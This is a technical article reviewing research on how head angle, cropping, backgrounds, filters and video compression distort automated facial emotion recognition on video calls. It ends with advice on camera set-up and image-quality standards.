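People also misread tipped faces, though experiments disagree about which emotion they see. Kappas and colleagues filmed four actors from 40 degrees below, straight on and 40 degrees above. They predicted from the shape of the mouth that neutral faces would look happier from above. But the 16 students who rated the clips judged faces filmed from below as more positive and less negative. The researchers thought the students had most likely relied on the brows, which look lowered from above. The effect varied between actors, perhaps because some had deeper eye sockets.

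In a second experiment, 19 students rated a neutral line drawing of a face, rotated in steps of 5 degrees up to 30 degrees each way. The face looked angrier from above and sadder from below. When the students saw only its lower half, it looked happier from above, as expected from the geometry of the mouth, but this effect disappeared when they saw the whole face. Both experiments suggest that the upper face affects judgments more than the lower face, and that a view from above makes a face look more negative. Their results conflict for the view from below, which made real faces look less sad but the drawing sadder.

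A third result comes from a wooden mask used in Noh, a traditional Japanese form of drama. In *Viewpoint Dependent Facial Expression Recognition*, Lyons, Plante and colleagues (2000) photographed the mask at inclinations from 30 degrees forward to 30 degrees back. British and Japanese viewers saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and pressed a key for "happy" or "sad". Within 15 degrees of upright, British viewers called the mask happy more often the further it tipped forward. Japanese viewers' "happy" answers peaked at 5 degrees forward and then fell. Both groups judged a scan of a real woman's neutral face happier when it was tipped forward and sadder when it was tipped back.

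*The Mysterious Noh Mask* reports that actors follow the opposite convention on stage, turning the mask up to signify joy and down to signify sorrow. It links the sad look of a tipped-back mask mainly to the inner brow appearing raised and the lip corners appearing lowered, the same combination as in the picture of the man at the kitchen table.

Lyons and colleagues offered only two answers, so viewers could not label a face tipped forward as angry. In five studies with 1,517 participants, Witkower and Tracy (2019), in *A Facial-Action Imposter*, found that a neutral face looked more dominant when the head tilted down and the eyes stayed on the viewer. The tilt made the eyebrows look lower and V-shaped, which imitates action unit 4, the lowered brow.

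The illusion doesn't depend on familiarity with Western films or portraits. Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Is a downwards head tilt a cross-cultural signal of dominance?*, showed a computer-generated face to 119 adults of the Mayangna, an indigenous people in Nicaragua, most of whom had never seen an American film. With a downward tilt of only 10 degrees, 84% of them picked the tilted face as the more dominant. When they could see only the eyes and eyebrows, 72% did. This study measured perceived dominance rather than anger, but PsyPost's *head tilt plays an important role in communicating emotions* describes follow-up work in which a downward tilt made anger look more intense and weakened surprise, disgust, fear and happiness.

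A camera above eye level therefore probably makes a resting face look sterner, at least when viewers can choose a word like "angry" or "dominant" to describe it. The evidence on cameras below eye level is too mixed to predict the error. The software may also learn these illusions from the labels people gave its training pictures.

### Whether software makes the same error

In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons recalls that the Noh results convinced him that automatic recognisers would have to allow for head position. Kuznetsova and Kimmelman (2024) found that two widely used programs still had trouble doing this in *Testing MediaPipe Holistic for Linguistic Analysis of Nonmanual Markers in Sign Languages*. The two linguists needed accurate brow measurements because raised brows can mark a question in sign languages.

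In one test, a person tipped their head up and down on camera, keeping their eyebrows either relaxed or raised throughout. OpenFace and MediaPipe measured the distance from eyes to brows. Both programs estimate facial landmarks in three dimensions, so a user can in principle rotate the estimated head to face forward and get the same brow distance at every angle.

In practice, the distance changed with pitch in both programs. OpenFace placed the brows too low when the head tipped down and too high when it tipped up, which matches the geometry and the illusion that Witkower and Tracy found. MediaPipe made the opposite errors. The next table gives the average error for the inner brow, on a scale from 0 to 1, across three filming distances.

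| Head movement and brows | OpenFace | MediaPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Tipped down, brows relaxed | .05 to .08 | .10 |
| Tipped up, brows relaxed | .20 to .22 | .10 to .12 |
| Tipped down, brows raised | .07 to .10 | .12 to .15 |
| Tipped up, brows raised | .10 to .24 | .27 to .32 |

A low laptop makes the head appear tipped up, which caused the largest errors in both programs. OpenFace would tend to report a raised brow on a resting face. MediaPipe would tend to miss a real one, because its error was large enough to make raised brows look relaxed. Two video-call tools built on these programs could therefore disagree about the same caller's expression just because the laptop is low.

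The distortion can be partly corrected. In earlier work with nine signers, OpenFace's error almost completely hid the brow movements that mark questions. The researchers then trained a second model on sentences without brow movement to estimate how far each head angle shifts the reading. They used it to correct the measurements from the other sentences, and the results agreed with what the signers had done. Kuznetsova and Kimmelman expect MediaPipe to be harder to correct, because its error depends on whether the brows are raised.

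Their test measured brow position in one person, not emotion labels, so the step from a misplaced brow to a wrong label is an inference. It is a strong one for programs that calculate emotions from action units. *AFFDEX 2.0*, by Bishay, Preston and colleagues, describes one such program, a commercial toolkit that computes anger as a weighted sum. A lowered brow adds to the sum and raised brows subtract from it, so a brow wrongly measured as raised would lower the anger score. The toolkit also subtracts a baseline calculated from earlier frames, which should reduce a constant error but may not correct one that appears when a caller suddenly leans in. A network that predicts emotion labels directly from pictures may have learned to allow for pitch, if its training pictures included enough variation in it.

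### How far a head can turn

*Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (Namba and colleagues, 2021) directly compares how programs handle yaw. Twelve Japanese people imitated photographs of six emotional expressions while four cameras filmed them from the front and from 15, 30 and 45 degrees to one side. Two certified coders listed the action units in the frontal pictures, and the researchers checked how well each program's scores agreed with that list at every angle.

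FaceReader's agreement with the coders stayed level up to 30 degrees and dropped sharply at 45. The drop was especially large for raised brows, raised upper eyelids and an open mouth, which make up the textbook expression of surprise. OpenFace was the most accurate of the three programs overall, but its accuracy declined gradually as the face turned. Py-Feat was the least accurate and showed no reliable change with angle, partly because it did poorly even on frontal faces.

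The test was easier for the programs than a real call would be. FaceReader could process all 72 frontal pictures but only 60 of the 72 at 45 degrees, and the comparison left out the ones it failed on. The scores at 45 degrees are therefore closer to accuracy on detected faces than to overall accuracy. A fourth program, the AFAR toolbox, gave usable readings for only 16 of the 72 pictures at 45 degrees, so the researchers dropped it from the main results.

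Some facial movements were harder to detect than others when the head was turned. All three programs detected raised lip corners well at most angles; the exception was FaceReader at 45 degrees. OpenFace got worse at detecting lowered lip corners and tightened lips at 45 degrees. A tool with this pattern would still detect a caller's smiles while he looked at a second monitor, but would miss more signs of displeasure.

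People cope better with yaw. Matsumoto and Hwang (2011) found no difference in how accurately people recognised emotions from frontal and profile views of the same expressions, although Namba and colleagues cite a more recent study in which frontal views had an advantage.

*Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses* (Tősér, Jeni and colleagues, 2016) reports that in earlier work, action unit detection became seriously degraded beyond 15 to 20 degrees. FaceReader's results stayed level up to 30 degrees, which suggests that this limit no longer applied to every program by 2021. However, the FaceReader test compared about 70 posed pictures per angle, so it could easily have missed a modest decline.

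Tősér and colleagues addressed the problem by training a network on more angles. They took three-dimensional recordings of people reacting to events such as a loud noise or a bad smell, and rendered the faces by computer from many directions, with yaw up to 90 degrees and pitch up to 54 degrees either way. On average, the network trained on these views performed almost as well at large angles as at small ones. Pitch still affected its results for the inner-brow raise, the lowered brow and the tightened lips more than for other movements. Two of these three are in the brow, where pitch does the most to imitate or hide an expression. The test views were also renderings, without the lens distortion or bad light of a real call.

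Callers often combine angles, for example by looking up from a low laptop at a second screen. *Impact of facial landmark localization on facial expression recognition* (2019) measured how much accuracy three landmark finders lost on neutral faces when the head moved. Diagonal movement was the hardest for all three, lowering their accuracy scores by 10 to 31 points compared with frontal faces. Two of the programs lost more accuracy to yaw than to pitch, and only the third program's results support the paper's claim that pitch is especially difficult.

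Newer evidence on pitch is encouraging but indirect, because it comes from babies. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* tested FaceReader's version for babies and found that yaw and pitch within 30 degrees reduced accuracy only slightly. For smiling, brow lowering and lip stretching, accuracy at 20 to 30 degrees stayed within 5% of accuracy at smaller angles. Babies' faces have different proportions from adults', so these results may not carry over to an adult at a laptop.

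In *OpenFace 3.0*, Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025) trained a toolkit for adult faces on varied head positions and report better accuracy on non-frontal faces than with OpenFace 2.0. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) already describes the models in OpenFace 2.0 and Py-Feat as outdated. Namba and colleagues' ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a program now, but their method is easy to repeat with current programs.

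Tests across camera angles remain uncommon. Valstar, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues (*FERA 2017*, 2017) organised a contest on facial action units filmed from different views because it was hard to tell from existing results how methods coped with varied head positions. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) still described research on expressions from multiple views as relatively rare.

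### Tilted and cut-off faces in five commercial services

Yang and colleagues found that roll was still a problem when they rotated and cropped the posed portraits that they had also darkened and blurred, although researchers have often treated it as solved. *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017) found that yaw and pitch significantly affected the programs in its contest, but left roll out of the analysis on the grounds that any face detector would readily eliminate it. Each cell below gives overall accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests, with the detection rate in brackets, both in per cent.

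| Picture | Amazon | Baidu | Face++ | Azure | Affectiva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8 (100) | 95.8 (100) | 81.5 (100) | 84.7 (100) | 67.0 (97.4) |
| Roll of 15° | 87.4 (100) | 95.6 (100) | 81.6 (100) | 84.3 (100) | 66.2 (94.0) |
| Roll of 30° | 87.7 (100) | 95.2 (100) | 81.2 (100) | 80.2 (99.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Roll of 45° | 88.1 (100) | 93.2 (100) | 81.0 (100) | 3.1 (5.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
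| Top quarter missing | 73.0 (100) | 93.1 (100) | 81.2 (100) | 82.1 (100) | 5.6 (11.8) |
| Bottom quarter missing | 56.9 (100) | 72.9 (100) | 61.3 (100) | 50.5 (96.8) | 7.0 (12.9) |
| Top half missing | 54.9 (100) | 58.5 (90.3) | 47.0 (95.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Bottom half missing | 20.4 (99.8) | 29.4 (58.2) | 25.8 (99.5) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Left quarter missing | 87.2 (100) | 94.6 (100) | 77.0 (100) | 89.6 (100) | 4.7 (6.8) |
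| Left half missing | 76.5 (100) | 57.9 (88.8) | 35.7 (69.5) | 0.1 (0.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The rotations in the table are anticlockwise. Clockwise ones changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points more or less.

Roll, or sideways head tilt, barely affected Amazon, Baidu and Face++. Azure still worked at 30 degrees but detected only one face in twenty at 45, and Affectiva detected none at either angle. Both failures happened at face detection, before any alignment step could level the face. A caller resting his head on his hand could reach 30 degrees.

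Affectiva has since replaced the software. Bishay and colleagues describe a face detector trained on varied head positions, followed by a step that uses landmarks to level the face. The new version tracked faces 94.6% of the time in videos of people watching advertisements, up from 91.3% for the old one. They break this figure down by age, ethnicity, gender and glasses but not by head angle, so it doesn't show whether the problem with roll is gone.

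Cropping reduced accuracy more than roll did for the three services that handled roll well. The researchers labelled the cropped pictures by the direction in which they shifted the face, so the "down" pictures are missing the chin and the "up" pictures are missing the forehead. Losing the bottom quarter cut Amazon's accuracy from 86.8% to 56.9%, while losing the top quarter cut it only to 73.0%. Baidu, Face++ and Azure showed the same imbalance, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the services' reliance on the lower part of the face. The people in Kappas and colleagues' experiments relied more on the upper part.

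Tipping a laptop screen too far back lowers the caller's face in the picture and cuts off the chin. Tipping it too far forward cuts off the forehead, which did less harm to these four services' results. Phones probably produce cropped faces more often. Yang and colleagues cite a two-week study of front-camera pictures from 11 people's phones, in which the full face was visible only 29% of the time.

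Cropping a quarter of the face from one side made little difference to most services. Azure even scored higher with the left quarter missing than with the whole face, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. Affectiva was the exception. It found 6.8% of faces with the left quarter missing and 78.4% with the right quarter missing. These crops can't replace a test of yaw, because they cut a frontal face along a straight edge, whereas turning the head also changes the shape of what stays visible.

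With the bottom half missing, the services differed much as they had on the darkest pictures. Azure and Affectiva found almost no faces. Amazon still found 99.8% of them but labelled only 20.4% of the pictures correctly, not far above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven labels.

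## Checking the background and what the call software does to the picture

The wall behind a caller sometimes affects how a recogniser labels the face, even though most recognisers crop the face first. The call software also alters the picture before it reaches anyone else.

### A second face in the picture

A detector responds to anything arranged like a face. In *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, the computer scientist Gratch shows several failures his group found in research recordings. In one picture, a person was looking down in front of a portrait of Abraham Lincoln, and the detector marked Lincoln's face instead. In another, it marked the characters "0 1 0" on a Black participant's number tag as a face. In a third, a woman was touching her face, and the software mistook the space between her fingers for a mouth.

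The man at the kitchen table could run into the Lincoln problem if he has a framed holiday photo on his bookshelf. While he faces the camera, his face is much larger than the one in the photo. When he bends down to write a note, the detector may miss his face and detect the one in the photo instead. The host's dashboard would then show "happy" whenever he takes notes, and his detection rate would still look perfect.

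Programs that expect one person per camera need a rule for choosing between faces, such as taking the largest or the most central. Following one face from frame to frame keeps the program from suddenly switching to a photo, unless it started with the photo. Gratch's pictures don't show how often these mistakes happen, and he notes that face detection was improving quickly. He advises researchers to record people against uncluttered backgrounds.

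### What else is in the crop

Even a crop of the right face contains other things, such as hair, collar, headphones and wall. A face is roughly oval and a crop is a rectangle, so a face that touches all four sides fills about π/4 of it, or 79%. Many programs add a margin to avoid cutting off the chin. With a margin of 20% of the face's width and height on every side, the rectangle has 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times the area, and the face fills only 40% of it.

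*Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (2020) gives a small example of such surroundings affecting a model. It mapped which parts of three pictures contributed to the model's detection of action unit 1, a raised inner brow. In one picture the forehead contributed, as it should, but in another so did the hair and the area around the mouth and chin. In the third, a fringe covered part of the forehead, and the paper assumes that the hairstyle confused the model. The model was right all three times, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

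### Visible teeth as a shortcut

During training, a network learns any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that just happen to accompany an emotion. If photographers took most of a collection's happy pictures outdoors, a strip of green at the edge of the crop would help predict "happy". Engineers call this a shortcut, and it fails when the cue appears without the emotion.

In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use a cue in the face itself, visible teeth, as a shortcut for judging emotion. They took 3,500 pictures from AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the internet, with 500 for each of six emotions and 500 neutral. One person marked whether the teeth were visible in each picture. The researchers then asked ten vision-language models to choose one of the seven labels for each picture, and ran a specialised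 expression model for comparison.

Nearly all the models did better on pictures with visible teeth. The best model's average recall across the seven labels was .56 with teeth and .45 without, and the specialised model's was .46 and .39. The best model is called GPT-4o in the paper, but the results table lists the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The comparison uses different pictures rather than the same face with the mouth open and closed, so part of the gap may be because expressions that show teeth tend to be stronger.

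Teeth are also weak evidence of happiness, even in this collection. They were visible in 378 of the 500 happy pictures, but also in 329 of the fearful ones and 309 of the disgusted ones. A program that answered "happy" whenever it found teeth would be wrong in 78% of those cases.

The best model also had to report whether it detected teeth, and it sometimes reported teeth that weren't there. Its average recall on those pictures was only .33, and it labelled most of them happy, including every surprised face. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model treats teeth as a sign of a smile and a smile as a sign of happiness.

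The evidence for that order of events is weaker than it looks. The instructions put the emotion before the teeth, and their sample answer was a happy face with visible teeth. The model may have chosen "happy" first and then reported teeth to match. Its labels were also correct more often when it reported teeth that weren't visible (61%) than when it correctly reported none (50%), which suggests that many of the faces in the first group really were labelled happy in AffectNet.

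The researchers also measured how the model's descriptions of each face related to its rating of how pleasant the expression was. Raised eyebrows were associated with a rating .64 higher on a scale from −1 to 1, and visible teeth with a rating only .08 higher. A low laptop puts the camera below eye level, which makes resting brows look raised, so a model with this pattern might rate the caller as more cheerful than he is.

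Speech is a more obvious problem because it constantly shows the teeth. Gratch points out that in a single frame, a mouth saying "cheese" looks identical to a smiling one.

### Models that receive the whole room

Vision-language models often receive the entire frame, which can be reasonable because people use context too. *VIBE* (2025) cites an experiment in which people interpreted the same facial expression differently when the body posture changed. Some emotion models therefore use the surroundings by design. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026), for example, describes a model with a separate branch for the full scene.

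The background of a photograph can help show what someone is feeling, for example at a funeral or a football match. On a video call, the background is usually a wall in someone's home, which looks the same whether the caller is pleased or annoyed. It can bias all his readings in one direction without helping the software detect a change in his mood.

The clearest evidence of how strong that push can be comes from a test of action recognition, not emotion recognition. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) used videos that combine a person doing one action with the background of another. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text, had to choose among 400 actions from a single frame. It chose the person's action 4% of the time and the action that belonged to the background 15% of the time. When the background came from a weather forecast, it labeled 89% of the videos "presenting weather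 forecast". The bias was strongest for distinctive backgrounds that normally go with one action. Home offices are rarely tied that closely to one emotion, so the effect on emotion labels is probably smaller.

The written instruction also affects how much the context counts. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) used a 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to combine a face with its context. When the instruction was adjusted for how much the expression stood out, the correlation between the model's estimates of pleasantness and the reference ratings rose from .58 to .68. Two call tools built on the same model could give different readings of the same frame because their developers worded the instruction differently.

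### The bookshelf test

The best-known test of backgrounds in a commercial product was done by reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, who examined a Munich start-up's software for video job interviews in 2021. The broadcaster's guide *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes the test, and Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* identifies the company as Retorio. The software scored applicants on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers said it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions.

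The reporters made several hundred clips, changing one thing at a time. An actress answered the same interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. Video producers also edited recordings of a varied group of people, which left the performances unchanged.

Retorio's software rated one man much more conscientious and much less neurotic with a bookshelf or a picture behind him than in front of a plain wall. It rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. When one Black woman's video was darkened, the software scored her lower on agreeableness and higher on neuroticism. Changes to the sound, which the software supposedly also analysed, had little effect. Retorio responded to the findings on appearance by saying that such things also count in an ordinary job interview.

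The scores were for personality, which limits what the test can show about emotion labels. A person judging applicants might well associate books with conscientiousness, and a model trained on such judgments could learn the same association. Annotators seem less likely to link a bookshelf to anger or surprise. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, write that emotion recognition plays a central role in video hiring software, but that doesn't establish that Retorio's scores were based on emotion labels. Retorio's software also evidently used parts of the picture outside the face, which a recogniser that crops tightly to the face would discard.

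Research models of personality have given a different result. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) compared networks that received the face, the background or both, and found no evidence that adding the background improved their predictions of how viewers would rate someone's personality. This doesn't quite contradict the Retorio test, because swapping the background can change a model's score even if the background doesn't help it predict the right one.

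So the test is good evidence that furniture in the background can affect a commercial product described as analysing behaviour, but it doesn't establish how much a bookshelf changes an emotion label. The same method can test emotion recognisers. Anyone can edit a recording to give it two different backgrounds and run both versions through a recogniser, and any difference between the readings is then due to the edit.

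### Virtual backgrounds and filters

Callers often edit their own picture using the call program, which may brighten the image, smooth the skin, redirect the eyes and replace the background before sending it. The effects on emotion labels described below are deduced from how these features work, not measured.

For a virtual background, a model labels every pixel as person or surroundings, and the program then replaces or blurs the surroundings. This removes the faces in the holiday photo, but the new background may contain a face too. The inside of the person's face normally stays untouched, but the outline is less reliable. Hair, headphones and a raised hand can disappear for a few frames, and cutting off part of the chin could cause the same errors as tipping a laptop screen too far back. For a vision-language model that receives the whole frame, a virtual beach gives false context in place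 of the real surroundings. The edited clips in the Retorio test are similar, because their bookshelf was also fake.

Appearance filters smooth the skin but usually keep strong edges, such as the eyebrows and the outline of the lips. A lowered brow should therefore stay visible, but the accompanying crease above the nose may not. Software that relies on fine creases would lose more information than software that relies on the position of landmarks. Some filters also add make-up or reshape the eyebrows. In Choi and colleagues' study, software misread real make-up and eyebrow shapes as sadness, so these filters could plausibly cause the same error for a whole call.

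Low-light correction brightens the picture after the camera has taken it. It can make a dark face bright enough for a recogniser to handle well, but it can't recover lost detail, and the smoothing that programs apply to hide noise removes more of it.

Gaze correction redraws the eyes so the caller appears to look into the camera. A tool that estimates attention from the corrected picture can rate someone as attentive while they read email on a second monitor. Redrawing may also change how open the eyes look, which could alter the anger score.

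### Small tiles and compression

The program next shrinks the picture to a size the connection and the receiver's screen can handle. Suppose the man's face is 15 cm wide and takes up a fifth of the picture's width. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, his face covers 256 pixels, and a brow that drops by 2 mm moves about 3.4 pixels. In a tile 320 pixels wide, his face covers 64 pixels, and the same brow movement is less than one pixel. Many call services send several sizes and deliver a smaller one when the receiver shows the caller in a small tile. A host who switches from one large speaker to a grid of 25 people can therefore reduce the detail available to a tool on the host's computer.

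Compression then removes most of the remaining data. A 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 30 frames per second has about 27.6 million pixels each second. At 500 kilobits per second, the codec (the program that compresses the video) can use less than a fiftieth of a bit per pixel, compared with 24 bits in the uncompressed picture.

The video codec saves so much data partly by not sending what hasn't changed. It divides each frame into blocks, predicts each block from earlier frames, and sends only the difference between the prediction and the real picture, rounded more coarsely when fewer bits are available. In a simplified example, a faint crease that changes the brightness by 6 steps out of 255 disappears if the codec rounds to the nearest 16. The crease may appear late or not at all, while the outline of the head stays sharp enough for the call to look fine.

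### One video in 65 versions

Morjan and Cojocar (2025), in *Automatic Emotion Recognition from Videos. Does the video file format matter?*, measured what this does to emotion labels. They re-encoded one video of a person speaking, 9 minutes and 24 seconds long, into 65 versions that differed in file format, size and bitrate. They ran two pre-trained expression models, POSTER++ and DAN, on every frame in which a detector found the face. Nobody had labelled the video by hand, so they compared each model's labels with the same model's labels on the best version, an MP4 file at 720p and 1,000 kbps.

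The table gives the percentage of labels that stayed the same among frames where the detector still found a face. The MP4 files use H.264, a codec still common in video calls. Theora and H.263 are outdated.

| Version | POSTER++ | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| MP4, 720p, 500 kbps | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| MP4, 720p, 128 kbps | 84.8 | 91.9 |
| MP4, 480p, 1,000 kbps | 83.9 | 92.1 |
| MP4, 480p, 500 kbps | 83.9 | 92.0 |
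| MP4, 360p, 128 kbps | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| Theora, 720p, 128 kbps | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| H.263, 360p, 128 kbps | 45.9 | 70.1 |

Morjan and Cojocar conclude that moderate loss of quality has minimal impact on both models. That is fair for DAN but overstates how well POSTER++ copes, since it changed about one label in six when the picture shrank to 480p, even at a high bitrate. Shrinking the picture harmed POSTER++ slightly more than cutting the bitrate to 128 kbps at full size. Once the picture was small, lowering the bitrate made little further difference because the bits were spread over fewer pixels.

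Some of the changes seem to come from re-encoding alone. Converting the original to Windows Media at the same size and bitrate changed almost 10% of POSTER++'s labels. Many frames were probably borderline between two labels, such as neutral and a faint version of another emotion, so a tiny change in the pixels was enough to change the label. In one frame printed in the paper, the change was more obvious: POSTER++ labelled the speaker neutral at 720p and 1,000 kbps, and disgusted at 360p and 128 kbps.

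At 720p and 128 kbps, the WebM version kept 89.0% of POSTER++'s labels, more than the MP4 version. The paper attributes this to the newer VP9 codec, but its description of the method lists H.264 for the WebM files, so the result doesn't show which codec is better for a call.

These percentages also leave out faces the detector missed. With Theora at 720p and 128 kbps, it found 14% fewer faces than in the best version. Counting those as failures lowers POSTER++'s agreement from 58% to 50%. The detector, an old type called a Haar cascade, missed many faces even in the best version. The paper describes the face as visible in every frame, but the detector found it in only 13,216 of the approximately 16,900 frames in a video of that length, or 78%. A newer detector would probably miss fewer.

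The study measures how often a model gives the same label to different versions of a frame, not whether the label is correct. A model that called every frame neutral would score 100% on every version. A changed label can also be an improvement if the first was wrong. Suppose POSTER++ was right about 60% of the frames in the best version (an invented figure) and changed 15% of its labels on the compressed version. Its accuracy on the compressed version could be anywhere from 45%, if every change replaced a correct label with a wrong one, to 75%, if every change corrected a wrong label. Worse pictures seldom make a model more accurate, so its accuracy would probably be below 60%, but the study's results don't show by how much.

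The models' confidence often barely fell when compression changed their labels. On the Theora version at 720p and 128 kbps, POSTER++ changed 42% of its labels, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. If the frames with unchanged labels still averaged 0.86, those with changed labels averaged about 0.81, so the overall mean was not hiding many low scores. DAN's mean confidence rose very slightly on the MP4 version at 500 kbps, although 6% of its labels had changed. Confidence dropped noticeably only on the H.263 versions, to about 0.77 for POSTER++ and 0.72 for DAN. A tool that hides labels below a fixed confidence would therefore have let most of the changed labels through, so it would need other checks on the picture.

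All of this comes from one speaker in one video, and neighbouring frames are so alike that the 13,216 frames provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated images would. The researchers also compressed a finished file, which gives the codec more time than it has in a live call. There it has a fraction of a second per frame, so the picture at the same bitrate may be worse. The H.264 figures are the relevant ones for current calls, and they suggest that compression changes a minority of labels.

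### Frozen pictures and missing frames

A poor connection also loses data. The receiving program may then skip frames, show a smeared picture or hold the last good frame until new data arrives. If it holds a frame for three seconds and the recogniser keeps reading at 30 frames per second, that one frame produces 90 identical labels. If the picture freezes while the caller's mouth is open mid-word, those labels could all be "surprised" and make up a tenth of a 30-second average.

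Missing frames matter most for short expressions. A tool that reads one frame per second has a 50% chance of catching an expression that lasts half a second, and a 25% chance of catching one that lasts a quarter of a second. Dropped frames lower those chances further.

Even on a perfect connection, vision-language models skip frames because they can take in only a limited number of images at once. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, on video clips of emotional expressions. Accuracy rose at first as the models received more frames, then fell as the frames used up the available input space. Shuffling the frames hardly changed the results, so the models were making little use of how the expression developed. When a call drops a frame, such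 a model loses evidence that the neighbouring frames may not replace. Agarwal and colleagues did not test lost frames, so their results do not establish how large this effect would be on a real call.

### Before or after transmission

A recogniser on the caller's computer can analyse the camera picture before filters, shrinking, compression and losses change it, while one on the host's computer receives the picture afterwards. If both ran POSTER++ on a 720p call at 128 kbps, Morjan and Cojocar's figures suggest their results would differ on about one frame in seven, not counting the effects of filters or frozen pictures. They would differ more often if the host had the caller in a small tile. The picture in a meeting recording can differ from both of these, since the service may shrink and compress it again to save it.

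If the recogniser reads the picture straight from the camera, a bad connection can't affect the label, which takes only a few bytes to send. Differences between two callers' labels are then less likely to come from their broadband. But the camera picture still contains the photo on the bookshelf that a virtual background would have removed, and a face that low-light correction would have brightened. Some tools on the caller's computer instead read the picture after the filters and before compression, so a developer needs to know exactly which version reaches the recogniser, and a tester needs to record that version.

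## What camera set-up and calibration can and cannot fix

People use "calibration" for four different jobs. The first is camera set-up, which means placing the camera and lights. The second is adjusting exposure, which controls the picture's brightness, and white balance, which corrects for the colour of the light. The third is recording a person's resting face as a personal baseline, which the software uses to correct later readings of that person. The fourth is adapting the recognition model itself to suit new pictures. A vendor who calls a tool "calibrated" may have done only one of these, leaving faults that the others might have fixed.

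### Setting up the camera and lights

Some of the most detailed public set-up instructions come from Noldus, the Dutch company that sells FaceReader. Its manual, *FaceReader 10*, updated in July 2026, explains what to do but doesn't give measurements of how much each step improves accuracy. Other researchers' experiments support some of the steps, and the rest are Noldus' advice.

1. Place the camera directly in front of the face and slightly below eye level. If the man at the kitchen table raises his laptop by 20 cm, the camera's upward angle falls from about 27 degrees to 6, though he will need a separate keyboard. Tests on turned and tipped heads support a frontal view. The preference for slightly below eye level over exactly level is Noldus's advice.
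2. Sit between 50 cm and 1 m from the camera. Noldus gives this range for measuring heart rate, not expressions. Sitting closer enlarges the nose, and sitting further away costs detail. With a lens that covers 70 degrees and a picture 640 pixels wide, the smallest that Noldus supports, a 15 cm face covers about 114 pixels at 60 cm and 69 at 1 m.
3. Light the face from the front with soft, diffuse light. A window that the caller faces works well, but cover any windows to the side or behind. Ceiling lights cast shadows under the brows and nose. This step has good experimental support, since Stratou and colleagues changed brow scores just by moving the light.
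4. Set the exposure for the face and ignore the background. The physics supports this, and so do the tests on darkened and brightened portraits.
5. Keep the whole face visible, from forehead to chin, without a hand or mug in front of it. Noldus' *Questions & answers FaceReader Masterclass* describes the program as quite tolerant of partly covered faces because it uses whatever is visible. That doesn't recover a hidden mouth, and losing the chin clearly reduced accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests.
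6. Make a test recording in the call program itself. A minute of listening, talking and looking at a second screen shows whether the software keeps finding the face and whether a resting face reads as neutral. This is a practical check, and it can't establish how accurate the labels are.

Noldus also says the intensity and colour of the light matter less than its direction. The York experiment only partly supports this, because the software's readings got worse in the dark room.

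Even the recommended camera positions leave some error. Noldus warns of a small, unquantified bias towards "angry" with the camera on top of the monitor and towards "surprised" with the camera below it, and explains that people tend to tilt their heads when they show these emotions. Both biases also fit the geometry, since brows look lower from above and higher from below.

Judging the exposure takes the most skill. In a good picture, the pupils and eyebrows are nearly black, the whites of the eyes are nearly white, and the skin shows a range of tones in between. Noldus recommends checking this with a histogram of the face area alone, which shows how many pixels have each brightness. FaceReader can't draw one, so the user has to take a screenshot and open it in an image editor. According to the manual, the default settings often show too little variation in dark or very pale skin, so Noldus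 advises raising brightness and contrast for dark skin and lowering both for very pale skin.

If the camera allows it, locking the exposure and white balance stops them from readjusting whenever the screen changes. But the locked settings will no longer match the light when the sun comes out, so locking works better in a room with steady light.

Even with a careful set-up, software cannot read the face in some frames. Owada, Kojima and colleagues (2018), in *Computer-analyzed facial expression as a surrogate marker*, filmed 18 autistic men and 17 other men during a structured assessment. The examiner adjusted the camera for each man, and an operator monitored the analysis. On average, an older version of FaceReader could read the face in 87% of the autistic men's frames and 91% of the other men's. The researchers also excluded three of 54 clips because the men had covered their faces with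 their hands.

Even in a laboratory, software reads ordinary people's faces less accurately than actors' faces. Höfling, Alpers and colleagues (2022) note in *What's in a face* that software makes more errors on untrained participants than on standard pictures of intense, posed expressions.

### A quality standard made for identity photos

Developers can use tools from face recognition to check pictures automatically. ISO/IEC 29794-5 is an international standard for measuring the quality of a face picture, and OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) is the free program that implements it. The program's first stable version dates from August 2024 and the standard from April 2025, according to *OFIQ*, a briefing from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border and police databases.

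The software gives each picture an overall score from 0 to 100 and separate scores for particular qualities. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2024) lists qualities including even lighting, under- and overexposure, sharpness, compression damage, head angle, hidden parts of the face and the distance between the eyes. The separate scores are more useful for a call tool because it can use them to tell callers what to change, for example when their face is too dark.

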